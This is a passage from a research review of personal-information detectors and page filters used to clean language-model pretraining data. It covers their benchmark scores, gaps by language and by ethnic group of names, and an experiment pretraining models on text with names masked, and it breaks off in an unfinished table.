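The new labels are disputable too. Two other language models reviewed a sample of the rejected examples and agreed with Hsu and Berlin in only 68% and 72% of cases. Some of the disputed examples contained formats that a well-informed reader would recognise, such as a Swiss social security number. Hsu and Berlin's own detector had the highest recall in 11 of 14 comparisons by category under their labels, and in nine under the original ones.

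Merging benchmarks makes such conflicts worse. *PIIBench* (Jha, 2026) combined ten datasets and tested eight detectors. Presidio did best, with an F1 of 0.14. But about a quarter of the labelled items were financial reporting terms such as revenue and assets, which are not personal information and which Presidio does not look for. The merged "person" category also included eye colour and height. Presidio's F1 on email addresses was 0.13, which is implausibly low for a regex on such a regular format and suggests a problem with how the test aligned detections with labels. PIIBench is therefore good evidence that incompatible labels ruin comparisons, but its scores don't reliably measure how much PII Presidio misses.

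### Other detectors and general models

Privacy Filter has the highest average F1 on Uppala's six tests, at 0.58, against 0.55 for GPT-4o, 0.49 for GLiNER and 0.37 for Presidio. Without AI4Privacy, GPT-4o leads, averaging 0.55 on the other five tests against 0.53 for Privacy Filter. AI4Privacy is also easy to learn. XLM-RoBERTa overtook Privacy Filter on it after fine-tuning on 500 examples, and reached 0.961 with the full training set. Zaratiana and colleagues left AI4Privacy out of their comparison because the developers of several public detectors had trained them on it.

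GPT-4o was strongest on SPY, where it found 95% of the personal details in the medical texts. Newer general models also do well on other tests. On REDACT, with overlap matching, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.636 and GPT-4.1 0.597, ahead of Privacy Filter at 0.512, GLiNER at 0.320 and Presidio at 0.195. The two general models led in all 25 languages. They are far too expensive to run over a whole pretraining corpus, but they could label samples for checking a cheaper detector.

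Tests on real documents are rarer. *RedactionBench* (Brynjólfsson, Jayakrishnan and colleagues, 2026) contains 200 hand-annotated documents, about half of them based on real forms, reports and other public files. It separates details that a redactor must always remove from details whose sensitivity depends on context. A detector's score rises with its coverage of the first group and falls with false positives, but leaving the second group in does not lower it. General models with software tools averaged 0.71, Privacy Filter scored 0.58 and the best GLiNER model scored 0.47.

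The researchers also asked 85 people to redact some of the documents. Participants agreed with the labels on 89.4% of the mandatory details and 94.1% of the safe text, but on only 47.7% of the context-dependent details. People disagree so much about context-dependent details that no detector can match most people's judgments on nearly all of them, so a benchmark that labels them all one way or the other partly measures whether a detector agrees with its builders.

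*Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) tested four commercial and open-source detectors on 1,773 hand-annotated documents from a large collection of scans. Presidio flagged 97% of the documents that contained a US Social Security number, Google's detector 93%, Amazon's 77% and Microsoft Azure's 70%. Presidio comes last in most of the other comparisons here, so its lead on Social Security numbers shows how well pattern matching can work on a detail with a fixed format. None of the four could tell a home address or phone number from an employer's, and seven of the eleven sensitive types that the annotators recorded were not covered by any of them.

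Several newer detectors outscore Privacy Filter, although usually on tests that suit them. *Meddies-PII* (2026) describes a clinical detector that came first in all twelve languages of another AI4Privacy dataset. On the developers' own benchmark, it scored 0.878, against 0.540 for Privacy Filter. Graehl's *Strong Multilingual Privacy Tagging at Encoder Speed* (2026) describes a tagger for 35 languages, trained on web pages, court judgments and medical case reports labelled by language models, and on older human-labelled collections. The tagger reached an F1 of 0.882 on human-labelled text in seven languages, compared with 0.691 for GLiNER2, a successor to GLiNER, and 0.614 for Presidio. The best version of Privacy Filter that Graehl tested, a multilingual fine-tune by another developer, scored 0.370.

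The test favours Graehl's tagger because the tagger's training data included other parts of the same human-labelled collections, and because the scoring counts organisations and general locations, which OpenAI designed its filter to ignore. The tagger led GLiNER2 by 19 points on this test, but by seven on separate text labelled by a language model.

### Differences by type of detail

Uppala reports that Privacy Filter does best on details with a regular format. Its average F1 was 0.78 for email addresses and 0.76 for phone numbers, compared with 0.59 for account numbers, 0.55 for dates, 0.49 for postal addresses and 0.40 for people's names. A plausible explanation is that email addresses look much the same everywhere, while names and street addresses vary between languages and cultures.

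But these averages do not match the separate results that Uppala reports for five datasets. The last row of the table is calculated from those separate results.

| Dataset | Names | Email | Phone | Address | Account number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI4Privacy | 0.777 | 0.969 | 0.933 | 0.853 | 0.958 |
| Gretel | 0.795 | 0.659 | 0.589 | 0.561 | 0.389 |
| Kiji (English) | 0.394 | 0.975 | 0.920 | 0.304 | 0.856 |
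| SPY medical | 0.406 | 0.504 | 0.485 | 0.456 | 0.672 |
| SPY legal | 0.453 | 0.459 | 0.441 | 0.411 | 0.577 |
| Mean of the five | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.67 | 0.52 | 0.69 |

The reported averages may include datasets that Uppala does not list separately. On the five datasets listed here, addresses are harder to detect than names, and names are the easiest type in the financial documents. The ranking of types seems to depend heavily on the text and on whose names the dataset builders labelled. Even for email addresses, which any detector should find easily, scores fall to about 0.5 on SPY, where the labels leave out other people's email addresses.

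OpenAI's own tests suggest a different weakness, that the filter relies on nearby words. De Bourcy and colleagues tested it on about 1,200 English examples of each of three kinds: those with a clue before the personal detail ("This is my home landline number:"), those with a clue after it, and those with only the detail. The table shows recall.

| Type | Clue before | Clue after | No clue |
|---|---|---|---|
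| Email address | 1.000 | 0.974 | 0.962 |
| Name | 0.994 | 0.955 | 0.885 |
| Phone number | 0.919 | 0.574 | 0.318 |
| Date | 0.894 | 0.496 | 0.220 |
| Postal address | 0.414 | 0.368 | 0.214 |

When the surrounding text gave no clue, the filter found nearly nine in ten names but fewer than a third of phone numbers. The missed phone numbers are understandable, since a string of digits could be a part number. That ambiguity doesn't explain the filter's low recall on addresses, even with a clue.

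Partial mentions of personal information are even harder for pattern-based tools to detect. In REDACT, these include initials and the last four digits of identity numbers. Presidio found 2% of the partial mentions and 23% of the complete ones, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 84% of the partial ones.

### Differences by language and script

Uppala found that Privacy Filter's F1 on the MultiCoNER v2 test averaged 0.212 for seven languages in Latin script, but was 0.038 for Arabic script and 0.027 for Cyrillic. Each non-Latin script is represented by a single language. The last column shows the average number of tokens per word produced by the filter's tokeniser, the software that splits text into tokens.

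| Script | Language tested | F1 | Tokens per word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devanagari | Hindi | 0.268 | 1.94 |
| Latin | Seven languages | 0.212 | 1.40 (English) |
| Bengali | Bengali | 0.198 | 2.42 |
| Chinese | Chinese | 0.138 | 1.46 |
| Arabic | Farsi | 0.038 | 1.65 |
| Cyrillic | Ukrainian | 0.027 | 2.16 |

These figures mostly reflect whether the filter removes the names of notable people, not how well it finds personal information. Fetahu, Chen and colleagues (2023) built the dataset, described in *MultiCoNER v2*, from Wikipedia sentences to test general name recognition. Its classes of people include politicians, athletes, artists and scientists. The builders identified names by their links to Wikidata entries (*SemEval-2023 Task 2*, 2023), so nearly everyone labelled is notable enough to have one. Uppala kept only the people's names and counted each one the filter left in as a miss.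 But the filter should leave public figures' names in, so a filter that did this perfectly would score close to zero.

The builders also chose sentences with little context, put the words in lower case and removed the punctuation, which takes away clues that a detector would have on a normal page. They added simulated typing errors to the test sentences in Chinese and six of the languages in Latin script, but not in Farsi or Ukrainian.

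Results within the Latin group confirm that this test measures something other than PII detection. The filter scored only 0.05 in Italian and 0.07 in Portuguese, not much better than in Farsi, but it scored 0.921 and 0.933 in those two languages on OpenAI's PII tests.

The filter's avoidance of public figures does not explain why it scores seven times as high on Hindi as on Farsi. Uppala tested whether tokenisation could explain the gap, since tokenisers often split words in less common languages into many fragments, which could make names harder to recognise. If this were the cause, scores should fall as the number of tokens per word rises. But the filter scores 0.198 on Bengali, which has the most tokens per word, and 0.038 on Farsi, which has fewer than Hindi or Bengali. Uppala suspects gaps in the training data instead, but could not check because OpenAI has not published the data.

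OpenAI's own multilingual tests show much smaller differences between languages. On PII-Masking-300k, the filter's F1 ranged from 0.914 in Dutch to 0.934 in English. De Bourcy and colleagues also had language models write similar texts in 13 other languages, some rare or absent in the filter's synthetic training data. F1 was 0.758 in Hausa and between 0.850 and 0.933 in the other twelve, including 0.895 in Russian and 0.878 in both Arabic and Urdu. The filter can therefore find personal details in Cyrillic and Arabic script, at least in text written by a language model.

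The gap was wider on shorter texts with a clue before the detail. Recall was 0.956 in English but between 0.715 and 0.821 in the eleven other languages, with Turkish, Indonesian and Arabic lowest. On those figures, the filter misses at least four times as many details in the other languages as in English. The English figure is uncertain, because the model card's test of clues gives an overall recall of 0.863 for what appear to be the same 1,181 English examples. If 0.863 is the comparable figure, the filter misses between 1.3 and 2.1 times as many details in the other languages as in English.

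On Kiji's customer-support messages in six European languages, Uppala found F1 scores from 0.534 in Danish to 0.645 in Spanish, with English at 0.596. Presidio did worse in French, German and Spanish than in English, even with name-recognition models made for each language. For languages with few such tools, *An Evaluation Study of Hybrid Methods for Multilingual PII Detection* (Rajgarhia, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that combines regexes for local formats with a language model. In 13 such locales, the system's F1 was 82% higher than that of fine-tuned name-recognition models and 17% higher than that of language models alone.

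### From messages to web pages

Most of these benchmarks consist of messages, forms and records, which usually name private individuals. Pretraining corpora consist largely of web pages, where many of the people named are politicians, authors or athletes. A detector tuned for messages may therefore remove public knowledge from web pages, and Uppala's results on general name-recognition tests roughly indicate how much.

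On the English part of MultiCoNER, Privacy Filter had a recall of 0.281. Nearly all the people in that test have Wikidata entries, so the figure is better read as an error rate, with more than a quarter of notable people wrongly marked as private. On CoNLL-2003, a collection of Reuters news stories, the filter marked 53% of all the labelled names, including those of people, places and organisations. Both tests use short sentences, and a full article would often make clear that a person is public. Even so, a model trained on news filtered this way could fail to learn much of what the stories report.

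If private details were ten times rarer on web pages than in Kiji's English messages, and the filter wrongly flagged text just as often per word, its precision would fall from 0.462 to about 0.08.

Graehl also found that scores transfer poorly to a new kind of text. An earlier version of the tagger did well on data from its training collections but much worse on court judgments of a kind it had not seen, so Graehl had language models label web text directly for the later versions.

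A detector that relies on nearby words can also miss private details on web pages. For example, a directory may list phone numbers under a single heading, far from most of the entries. De Bourcy and colleagues tested a related case, in which an early sentence defines a code word for an account number and the number appears much later. Recall dropped as the distance grew. Regexes don't rely on nearby words, so a pipeline that replaced its phone patterns with the filter could miss numbers that it used to catch.

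The filter works better than simple patterns when people disguise their contact details, as many do online to avoid automated collection. In a test of 85 examples with email and web addresses written in forms such as "name [at] site [dot] com", it found 97.6% of them. A standard email regex would find none of the email addresses written that way.

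## Whose names detectors miss, and whose pages filters remove

Benchmark averages can hide large differences between groups of people. A scrubber can under-protect a group by missing their names more often than other people's, which leaves those names in the corpus and the people exposed. It can also under-represent a group by removing more of the text about them, so that a model trained on the corpus learns less about them.

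An under-protected group needs a detector that recognises more of its names, while an under-represented group needs one that removes less, for instance by distinguishing public figures from private people. Lowering a detector's threshold reduces under-protection but worsens under-representation. Name detection causes neither problem in most of the open corpora described earlier, because their builders leave names in, but it can cause both in pipelines that remove names, such as StarCoder's.

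### Same sentences, different names

Researchers test whether a detector misses some groups' names more often than others' by putting different names into the same sentences. Any difference in miss rates must then come from the names.

Mansfield, Paullada and Howell (2022), in *Behind the Mask*, tested Presidio and the commercial detectors of Amazon and Google on 32 messages, many only a few words long, from real customer-service chats. They replaced the name in each message with thousands of others. The names came from US mortgage applications and New York City birth records, both of which supplied only first names, and from the list of members of Congress. The researchers assigned a name to a racial group if more than 75% of the people who had it (or, for the New York children, their mothers) identified with that group.

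Detectors may miss rare names more often, so the researchers also matched the mortgage names by how common they are in the US population. Few Asian and Pacific Islander names were as common as the Black and Hispanic ones, so the researchers used a separate set to compare Asian and Pacific Islander names with white names. The table shows the percentage of names that each detector missed.

| Names | Detector | Asian and Pacific Islander | Black | Hispanic | White |
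|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mortgage set 1 | Amazon | – | 20.0 | 28.4 | 21.3 |
| | Google | – | 18.1 | 12.4 | 18.5 |
| | Presidio | – | 29.5 | 24.7 | 20.0 |
| Mortgage set 2 | Amazon | 38.2 | – | – | 25.3 |
| | Google | 51.2 | – | – | 18.6 |
| | Presidio | 29.2 | – | – | 25.8 |
| New York children | Amazon | 21.3 | 28.9 | 20.1 | 26.9 |
| | Google | 43.6 | 56.3 | 34.2 | 29.2 |
| | Presidio | 22.0 | 32.6 | 21.2 | 25.9 |
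| Congress (full names) | Amazon | 23.0 | 15.2 | 13.9 | 12.1 |
| | Google | 12.1 | 9.7 | 8.3 | 6.7 |
| | Presidio | 11.7 | 9.5 | 9.4 | 7.7 |

Google's service had the widest gaps. It missed 51.2% of Asian and Pacific Islander names in the second mortgage set, compared with 18.6% of similarly common white names. Among the New York children, it missed 56.3% of Black names and 29.2% of white names, including 62.8% of Black girls' names.

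Amazon's detector had smaller gaps, which were sometimes reversed. It missed more Asian and Pacific Islander names than white names in the mortgage records, but fewer in the New York records. Presidio had the fewest statistically significant gaps. Its widest gap was between Black and white names in the first mortgage set, which contained only 20 Black names. The three sources cover people of different ages and places, so a gap in one of them is weak evidence of how well a detector finds names from a whole racial group.

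If a developer had scrubbed a corpus with Google's service, and it had missed names at the rates in the second mortgage set, 512 of every 1,000 Asian and Pacific Islander names would have stayed in, compared with 186 of every 1,000 white names. Asian and Pacific Islander people would have been less protected, but a model trained on the corpus would have been trained on a larger share of their names.

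Miss rates would probably be lower on ordinary web pages, because most of the test used only a first name in a short message with few clues. All three detectors had their lowest overall miss rates on the members of Congress, whose surnames also appeared.

Short names and names with other meanings were the hardest to detect. The Asian and Pacific Islander names that detectors missed most often in the mortgage records nearly all had two letters, such as "My", "In" and "Do". Detectors missed first names with another meaning in English 42% of the time, compared with 24% for other first names. But length and meaning do not explain the whole gap between racial and ethnic groups. At nearly every name length, detectors missed Asian and Pacific Islander names more often than white or Hispanic ones. They also missed "Egypt", a name given mainly to Black children, more often than "Georgia", given mainly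 to white ones.

### A larger test on medical notes

*In the Name of Fairness* (Xiao, Lim and colleagues, 2023) tested nine detectors on 16,000 medical notes, made by putting full names into 100 hospital discharge records that averaged about 13,000 characters. The racial comparison used first names of medium popularity in every group.

Eight of the nine detectors showed statistically significant differences between racial groups. The commercial services of Amazon, Google and Microsoft all found white and Hispanic names more reliably than Black and Asian ones. On average, the nine detectors were better at finding rare white names than moderately common Asian names.

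These gaps were much smaller than the worst ones in the customer-service test. Both studies summarise a detector's gap as the average distance between each group's miss rate and the overall rate. For Google's service, the average was 2.5 percentage points in the medical notes, 16.3 in the second mortgage set and 2.2 among members of Congress. The medical notes and the Congress set both used full names, which suggests that including a surname removes much of the disparity. That would not help people who appear by first name alone, as many do in comments and forum posts.

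As in the earlier study, names with other meanings were the hardest to find. The two names with the lowest recall both began with "An", and "Cleveland Spikes" had the fifth lowest. Xiao and colleagues then tested only first names with a second meaning, such as "Faith", "Prince" and "Young". For most detectors, the racial groups ranked in much the same order as before, so ambiguity explains why some names are hard to detect but not why the groups differ.

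Notes with long medication lists were also difficult, because a name in the middle of a list has almost no sentence around it. The same is true of an entry in a web directory.

### Newer tests

The results for Amazon and Google are three to four years old, and the companies may have changed their services since then. Newer tests cover Presidio, OpenAI's Privacy Filter and general language models.

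Zambare, Aghakasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Fair and Efficient De-identification*, filled English medical notes with invented names from several naming traditions. Besides Presidio, they tested BERT, a compact language model they had trained on notes with US names, and Llama, a general language model with 70 billion parameters. The table shows the share of names each found, women's before the slash and men's after.

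| Naming tradition | Presidio | BERT trained on US names | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| British | 0.97 / 0.97 | 1.00 / 1.00 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Mandarin | 0.97 / 0.96 | 0.92 / 0.90 | 0.99 / 0.98 |
| French | 0.93 / 0.95 | 0.90 / 0.96 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Spanish | 0.88 / 0.90 | 0.88 / 0.89 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Hindi | 0.84 / 0.84 | 0.58 / 0.60 | 0.99 / 0.99 |
| Bengali | 0.72 / 0.80 | 0.53 / 0.52 | 0.99 / 0.99 |

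Presidio missed 3% of British names but 20 to 28% of Bengali ones. It did as well on Mandarin names as on British ones, so a single figure for "Asian" names, like the ones in the US studies, can combine groups with very different miss rates.

Llama performed almost equally across all the groups, but 19 to 38% of what it masked in the notes with non-English names was not personal information. It processed about ten words a second on two GPUs, while BERT processed about 2,000 on one.

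General models also have trouble with unusual names. For *Can Large Language Models Really Recognize Your Name?*, Pham, Kairouz and colleagues (2025) collected more than 12,000 real names that differ by one letter from a place, an organisation, a syndrome, a mineral or a bacterium. The surname "Adomite", for example, resembles the mineral adamite. They put the names into two-sentence passages that would make sense with either meaning. GPT-5 found 97% of popular American first names but 72% of the unusual names, and only 12% of those that resembled minerals.

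This test is close to a worst case, because Pham and colleagues chose both the names and the passages to be ambiguous. Human volunteers recognised only about two-thirds of a sample of names that models often got wrong. Newer generations of models generally found more of the names, and instructions helped too. Gemini 2.5 Flash found 78% of the names at first, and 95% after the researchers warned it about unusual names and gave it a worked example. They did not group the names by race or country, so their results show that people with certain kinds of name are at a disadvantage, but not whether a particular community is.

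In *Algorithm Validation as a Policy Audit*, Walia, Nudell and Chohlas-Wood (2026) tested detectors on real police reports. California requires prosecutors to make a first charging decision from reports with names and mentions of race removed, and the researchers had built software to remove them. Privacy Filter left at least one name in 66.6% of 1,067 reports, compared with 71.3% for Presidio and 2.1% for the researchers' own system, which uses GPT-4.1.

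The measure is strict because one missed name counts as a failure even in a report of several thousand words, so the detectors probably missed a much smaller share of individual names. Privacy Filter may also have left officials' names in by design. These results show that names often survive in real documents, but not whose names, because Walia and colleagues did not compare miss rates by the race of the person named. De Bourcy and colleagues warn that Privacy Filter may miss uncommon names and names that follow regional conventions, but they give no figures by demographic group.

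### Closing the gaps

Training a detector on more varied names can help it miss fewer of them. Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned two of their nine detectors on medical notes containing names from all the groups in their study, then tested them on different names. Recall rose from 62% to 95% for spaCy and from 95% to 98% for NeuroNER, a detector made for medical notes. NeuroNER's average racial gap fell from 4.4 to 1.9 percentage points, while spaCy's hardly changed.

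Training on popular names instead widened the gaps. NeuroNER's racial gap rose to 6.5 points and its recall fell to 87%. The most popular American names belong mainly to white people, so a developer who fills synthetic training text with common names may make a detector worse at finding everyone else's names.

The names used to train a detector may not need to cover every community. When Zambare and colleagues trained BERT on all their naming traditions except the one they were testing, it still found at least 97.5% of the personal details in each case. That figure covers addresses, dates and other details as well as names. The same software generated all the details, and it has only a small stock of names for some languages, so real names could be harder to detect.

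A detector can also treat groups equally by removing text indiscriminately. Philter, a rule-based tool for medical notes, had no measurable racial gap in the tests by Xiao and colleagues, but 77% of what it marked as names were not names, and it missed 21% of the real ones. A corpus builder who judged detectors only by the difference between groups would choose Philter, even though it did the most damage to the text.

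### Harmless text that detectors remove

Common words that are also names cause false positives. The model-based designs in *Redacting Personal Data* would have masked "pallet jack", a warehouse tool, if the developer had not added a list of terms to leave alone. Such a list works for résumés in a few trades, but a pretraining corpus covers too many subjects for anyone to list all the terms.

Privacy Filter has similar trouble with the alphabet that pilots and radio operators use to spell words aloud. De Bourcy and colleagues tested it on 115 passages in which people spelled out personal details this way, and only 27% of its detections were correct. They attribute this to code words such as "Charlie" and "Oscar", which look like names. The filter could make the same mistake in text that contains no personal information, such as an aviation manual.

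Such errors can remove useful facts. Zambare and colleagues had a language model judge whether each sentence in their medical notes kept its clinical meaning after scrubbing. Presidio altered the meaning of about 11% of sentences, compared with 1 or 2% for the other detectors. Part of the reason may be that medical notes mention many drugs, diseases and procedures named after people.

In the tests described earlier, Privacy Filter sometimes mistook public figures for private people. Removing their names affects what a language model learns about them. To leave a public figure's name in, a detector must either have learned who the person is or find a clue in the text, such as an office or a profession. Local politicians, and public figures from countries that the detector's training data barely covers, are therefore probably at greater risk of having their names removed than world leaders.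 The tests described here did not check this, so this form of under-representation is plausible but unmeasured.

Number formats cause both problems. For example, the phone patterns tested on the Pile damage pages full of part numbers and leave phone numbers from most other countries unprotected.

A model that uses context can avoid some of these mistakes, but misleading context can also cause them. De Bourcy and colleagues wrote 178 passages that falsely described personal details, such as by introducing an account number as a sequence of dice rolls. Privacy Filter missed 31% of the details in these passages, and 27% of its detections were wrong.

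### Filters that remove whole pages

Developers also filter web pages for language, quality and offensive content. These filters can leave some groups under-represented, even though they don't look for personal details. Researchers have measured how filtering affects different groups more directly than they have measured how scrubbing does.

Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *AboutMe*, studied ten such filters on 10.3 million websites that had a page describing their creators. From these descriptions, they extracted each site's subject and, where possible, the creator's occupation and country. They then set the model-based filters to discard roughly the lowest-scoring tenth of pages and compared removal rates across these groups.

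Much of the difference in removal rates came from the pages' subject matter. A quality filter modelled on GPT-3's, which gives higher scores to text resembling Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit, removed 33% of pages by home inspectors and 24% of those by estate agents. Keeping only the top-scoring tenth of pages instead retained 38% of those by news correspondents. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower on all five model-based quality filters.

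One filter meant to keep only English text was 2.4 times as likely to remove pages associated with East Asia as pages associated with northern Europe. Some of the removed pages mixed English with another language. Others were in English but contained names of people, products or places that the software mistook for another language.

A language filter may discard a person's page because it contains an unfamiliar name, and if the filter keeps the page, a name detector may miss the name and leave it in. The same community could therefore be both under-represented and under-protected, although these studies did not follow the same pages through both steps.

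Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, studied the people mentioned in web text rather than the people who wrote it. They applied seven filters to samples of Common Crawl and counted how many mentions of people each one removed. They used Wikidata to classify the people mentioned by gender and by whether their origins were Western or post-colonial.

Filters for offensive content removed few mentions, but tended to affect women more. C4's list of banned words had the largest effect, removing 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of mentions of Western men. Among Western women, the occupation these filters removed most often was pornographic actor, so some of the difference comes from the sexual content that the word list was meant to catch.

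Quality filters had much larger effects, in the opposite direction. One that favours text resembling pages shared on Reddit removed 44.6% of mentions of Western men and 33.1% of mentions of Western women. Men greatly outnumbered women in the text before filtering, and every filter's effect on the balance was smaller than this original imbalance. Calculations from the study's counts put women at 21.5% of mentions before filtering, 21.2% after the banned-word filter and 24.7% after this quality filter.

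These results do not show how well a scrubber would find anyone's name. A page filter also affects privacy differently from a scrubber, because it removes the whole page, including any personal details. This protects the people described on the page but leaves them unrepresented in the training data.

The findings are more relevant to privacy rules that discard whole documents, such as Dolma's, which removes pages with more than five detections. Such a rule probably removes many club directories and small-business listings and could affect some communities more than others, but neither study tested one.

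### Which groups the tests cover

The comparisons cover names associated with white, Black, Hispanic, and Asian and Pacific Islander people in the United States. Zambare and colleagues add Mandarin, Hindi, Bengali, Spanish and French names, as well as names from several English-speaking countries. They left Arabic out of the full evaluation because their software could not generate every type of detail for it. None of these comparisons reports separate results for African naming traditions or for people who use a single name.

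Detectors are also largely untested on the names of Indigenous and multiracial Americans. Mansfield and colleagues found no first name in the mortgage records strongly associated with either group, and their data on Congress included only three Indigenous and six multiracial members. In the New York records, all three detectors missed gender-neutral names more often than girls' or boys' names, but there were only 13 gender-neutral names, too few for a statistical test. The studies have no separate data on transgender or non-binary people.

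All the name comparisons used English text from customer-service chats or medical notes, so the size of the gaps on web pages is unknown. The page-filter studies used web text, but Lucy and colleagues did not examine race or gender because few people state them on such pages. Stranisci and Hardmeier counted only people with Wikidata entries, which leaves out nearly all the private people scrubbing is meant to protect.

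## Models pretrained on anonymised text

Detector tests measure what a scrubber removes from a corpus. To measure how that removal affects a language model, researchers train models that differ only in whether their training text was scrubbed. These comparisons are rare because pretraining is expensive, and most use small models or start from a model already trained on unscrubbed text.

### An experiment that masked every kind of name

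The fullest comparison is in *Knowledgeless Language Models*, the 2026 paper cited earlier. Roi Cohen and colleagues trained pairs of models with 135 million to 3 billion parameters from scratch on 2.5 to 20 billion tokens. They trained one model in each pair on the original text and the other on a copy in which software had replaced the names, keeping the design, amount of text and training settings the same. They wanted models that rely on supplied documents instead of remembered facts, and they did not measure privacy.

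A neural NER model looked for eleven types of name: people, nationalities and religious or political groups, buildings, organisations, countries, states and cities (labelled GPE), other places, products, events, titles of works, laws, and languages. Software replaced each name with its type and a number, so a sentence might read "PERSON74 was born in GPE12". A name kept the same placeholder throughout a document, but each document had its own numbering, so the language model could not combine facts about one person from several articles.

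The software masked names, even those of countries, but left numbers and dates alone. None of its eleven types covers email addresses or phone numbers, so those presumably stayed in the text. Most corpus scrubbing does almost the reverse, removing contact details and leaving names in.

Cohen and colleagues then fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's training examples, because models trained so briefly need task-specific training. For the anonymised models, software replaced the names in these examples and in the test questions, then restored the real names in the answers.

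### Facts the models no longer recalled

In a closed-book test, a model must supply a fact without being given a document, so the test measures how well it recalls facts stored in its parameters. The table gives the percentage of correct answers on two such tests: LAMA, in which models complete factual statements, and SQuAD, in which they answer questions about Wikipedia articles.

| Model and training text | LAMA, original text | LAMA, anonymised | SQuAD, original text | SQuAD, anonymised |
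|---|---|---|---|---|
| 135 million parameters, 2.5 billion tokens | 12.5 | 0.7 | 11.2 | 0.4 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 2.5 billion tokens | 34.7 | 3.9 | 33.4 | 1.8 |
| 3 billion parameters, 2.5 billion tokens | 40.3 | 3.8 | 39.7 | 1.9 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens | 27.3 | 2.1 | 24.7 | 1.1 |
| 1.7 billion parameters, 20 billion tokens | 33.8 | 3.7 | 27.5 | 1.9 |

No anonymised model answered even 4% of the questions on either test. Larger models trained on the original text knew more, but making the anonymised models larger hardly helped. (The standard models learned fewer of these facts from 10 billion tokens than from 2.5 billion, probably because the smaller corpus was almost 90% Wikipedia.)

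The test procedure could have caused part of this collapse, but two other results suggest that it was not the main cause. If software turns "Where was Marie Curie born?" into "Where was PERSON74 born?", no model can answer. However, the researchers reported the same closed-book average for the anonymised 1.7-billion-parameter model, 2.9%, when they left real names in the test inputs. A standard model that they continued training on anonymised text also still answered 28.5% of the questions, down from 34.1%, which would hardly be possible if the names had been removed from the questions.

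A low score may also mean that a model rarely writes names, since names were rare in the anonymised training text. To look for knowledge that did not appear in the answers, Cohen and colleagues trained a simple classifier to identify entities from each model's internal activity. The classifier was correct 78.4% of the time with a standard model and 52.1% with an anonymised one. The anonymised model still held a good deal of information that distinguished one entity from another, but this test does not show whether it held facts about them.

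The model whose training switched to anonymised text partway through kept more than four-fifths of its recall. Anonymising only the later training data will therefore probably leave most of what a model learned earlier in place.

### Better answers from supplied documents

The anonymised models did better than the standard ones when a test supplied relevant text. The table compares the 1.7-billion-parameter models trained on 10 billion tokens. "Retrieved" means that a keyword search of Wikipedia returned five passages, which might not contain the answer.

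| Test | Task | Evidence | Original text | Anonymised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FEVER | Judge whether evidence supports a claim | Supplied | 84.1 | 93.9 |
| FEVER | Judge whether evidence supports a claim | Retrieved | 79.6 | 84.2 |
| HaluBench | Detect invented answers | Supplied | 68.1 | 77.2 |
| SQuAD | Answer questions about a passage | Supplied | 47.7 | 53.8 |
| Natural Questions | Answer questions people typed into a search engine | Retrieved | 35.7 | 44.9 |
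| TriviaQA | Answer trivia questions | Retrieved | 52.8 | 63.4 |

With retrieved passages, the score rose by a fifth on TriviaQA and a quarter on Natural Questions, but only 6% on FEVER. The advantage was larger when the search failed to find the right passage (62.7 against 54.3) than when it succeeded (89.4 against 86.1).

The anonymised models also declined to answer more often. On TriviaQA, the anonymised model declined 17% of questions and the standard one 10%. When the researchers let the models decide whether to search Wikipedia, the anonymised model searched for 56% of the Natural Questions and the standard one for 41%. The share of answers without support in the retrieved text fell from 21.5% to 13.2%.

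The anonymised models' confidence also better predicted whether they were right. Expected calibration error, the average gap between confidence and accuracy across answers grouped by confidence, was 0.083 for the anonymised models trained on 10 billion tokens and 0.115 for the standard ones. On LAMA with supplied text, the researchers set a confidence level below which each model would not answer. The anonymised models then got 59.0% of the answers they gave right, compared with 41.6% for the standard models, averaged over five pairs.

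These confidence figures are not fully comparable. Cohen and colleagues measured confidence as the probability of an answer's first token. Each placeholder is a single token, so an anonymised model's first token can be the entire answer, whereas a standard model's may be only "San", which begins the names of many cities. Some of the improvement in calibration could come from this difference.

### How placeholders make the tests easier

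The placeholders may also have made the reading tests easier. One FEVER claim is that the actor who played Jack in *Titanic* was born in Los Angeles. In the anonymised evidence, PERSON442 portrayed the character and PERSON442 was born in GPE861, the code that also replaces Los Angeles in the claim. A model can largely solve this by matching codes. The anonymised model correctly judged the claim true, while the standard model, reading the real names, answered that there was not enough information.

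When Cohen and colleagues gave an anonymised model FEVER claims and evidence with the real names, its score fell from 93.8 to 89.6. The standard model trained on 10 billion tokens scored 84.1. If the two tests used comparable models, nearly half of the ten-point gain over the standard model depended on placeholders in the test. A standard model fine-tuned and tested on anonymised text would be the natural control, but they do not report one.

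PIQA, a test of everyday physical reasoning, provides the stronger evidence that pretraining on anonymised text helps. The score rose from 73.7 to 79.2, and matching codes cannot explain much of this rise because the questions contain few names. However, the software sometimes masked ordinary words even in common-sense tests. In a question about whether a microwave would heat a brick faster than a glass of water, it replaced "microwave" with a product code. The anonymised model still correctly answered no.

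Other ways of corrupting the training text helped much less than placeholders. On Natural Questions with retrieval, placeholders raised the score from 35.7 to 44.9, while randomly masking the same number of tokens raised it to 36.9 and swapping names for others of the same type raised it to 38.1. Random masking lowered the closed-book score only from 34.1% to 28.7%, so the collapse in recall came from losing the names rather than from the amount of text lost.

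Anonymised pretraining did not reduce general language ability. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks, a billion-parameter model averaged 65.8 after anonymised pretraining and 64.4 after ordinary pretraining. However, the anonymised models had a much higher loss, which measures how badly a model predicts text. After 10 billion tokens, their loss on held-out text was 2.26 instead of 0.95. Much of that gap is unavoidable, because no model can predict an arbitrary code number as easily as a familiar name.

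The size of the gains is less certain than their direction. With the same amount of training text, the standard 1.7-billion-parameter model averages 50.6 on four factual tests in the main results but 43.1 in the ablations, where the researchers varied one part of the method at a time. The paper also reports no repeated training runs, which would show how much scores vary by chance.

### When software masks only some names

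In one ablation, Cohen and colleagues replaced only a random subset of the names the detector found. The detector caught about 87% of all names, so the second column of the table gives the estimated share of all names replaced. The scores are averages for the 1.7-billion-parameter model trained on 2.5 billion tokens.

| Share of detected names replaced | Approximate share of all names | Closed-book recall | Factual tests with evidence |
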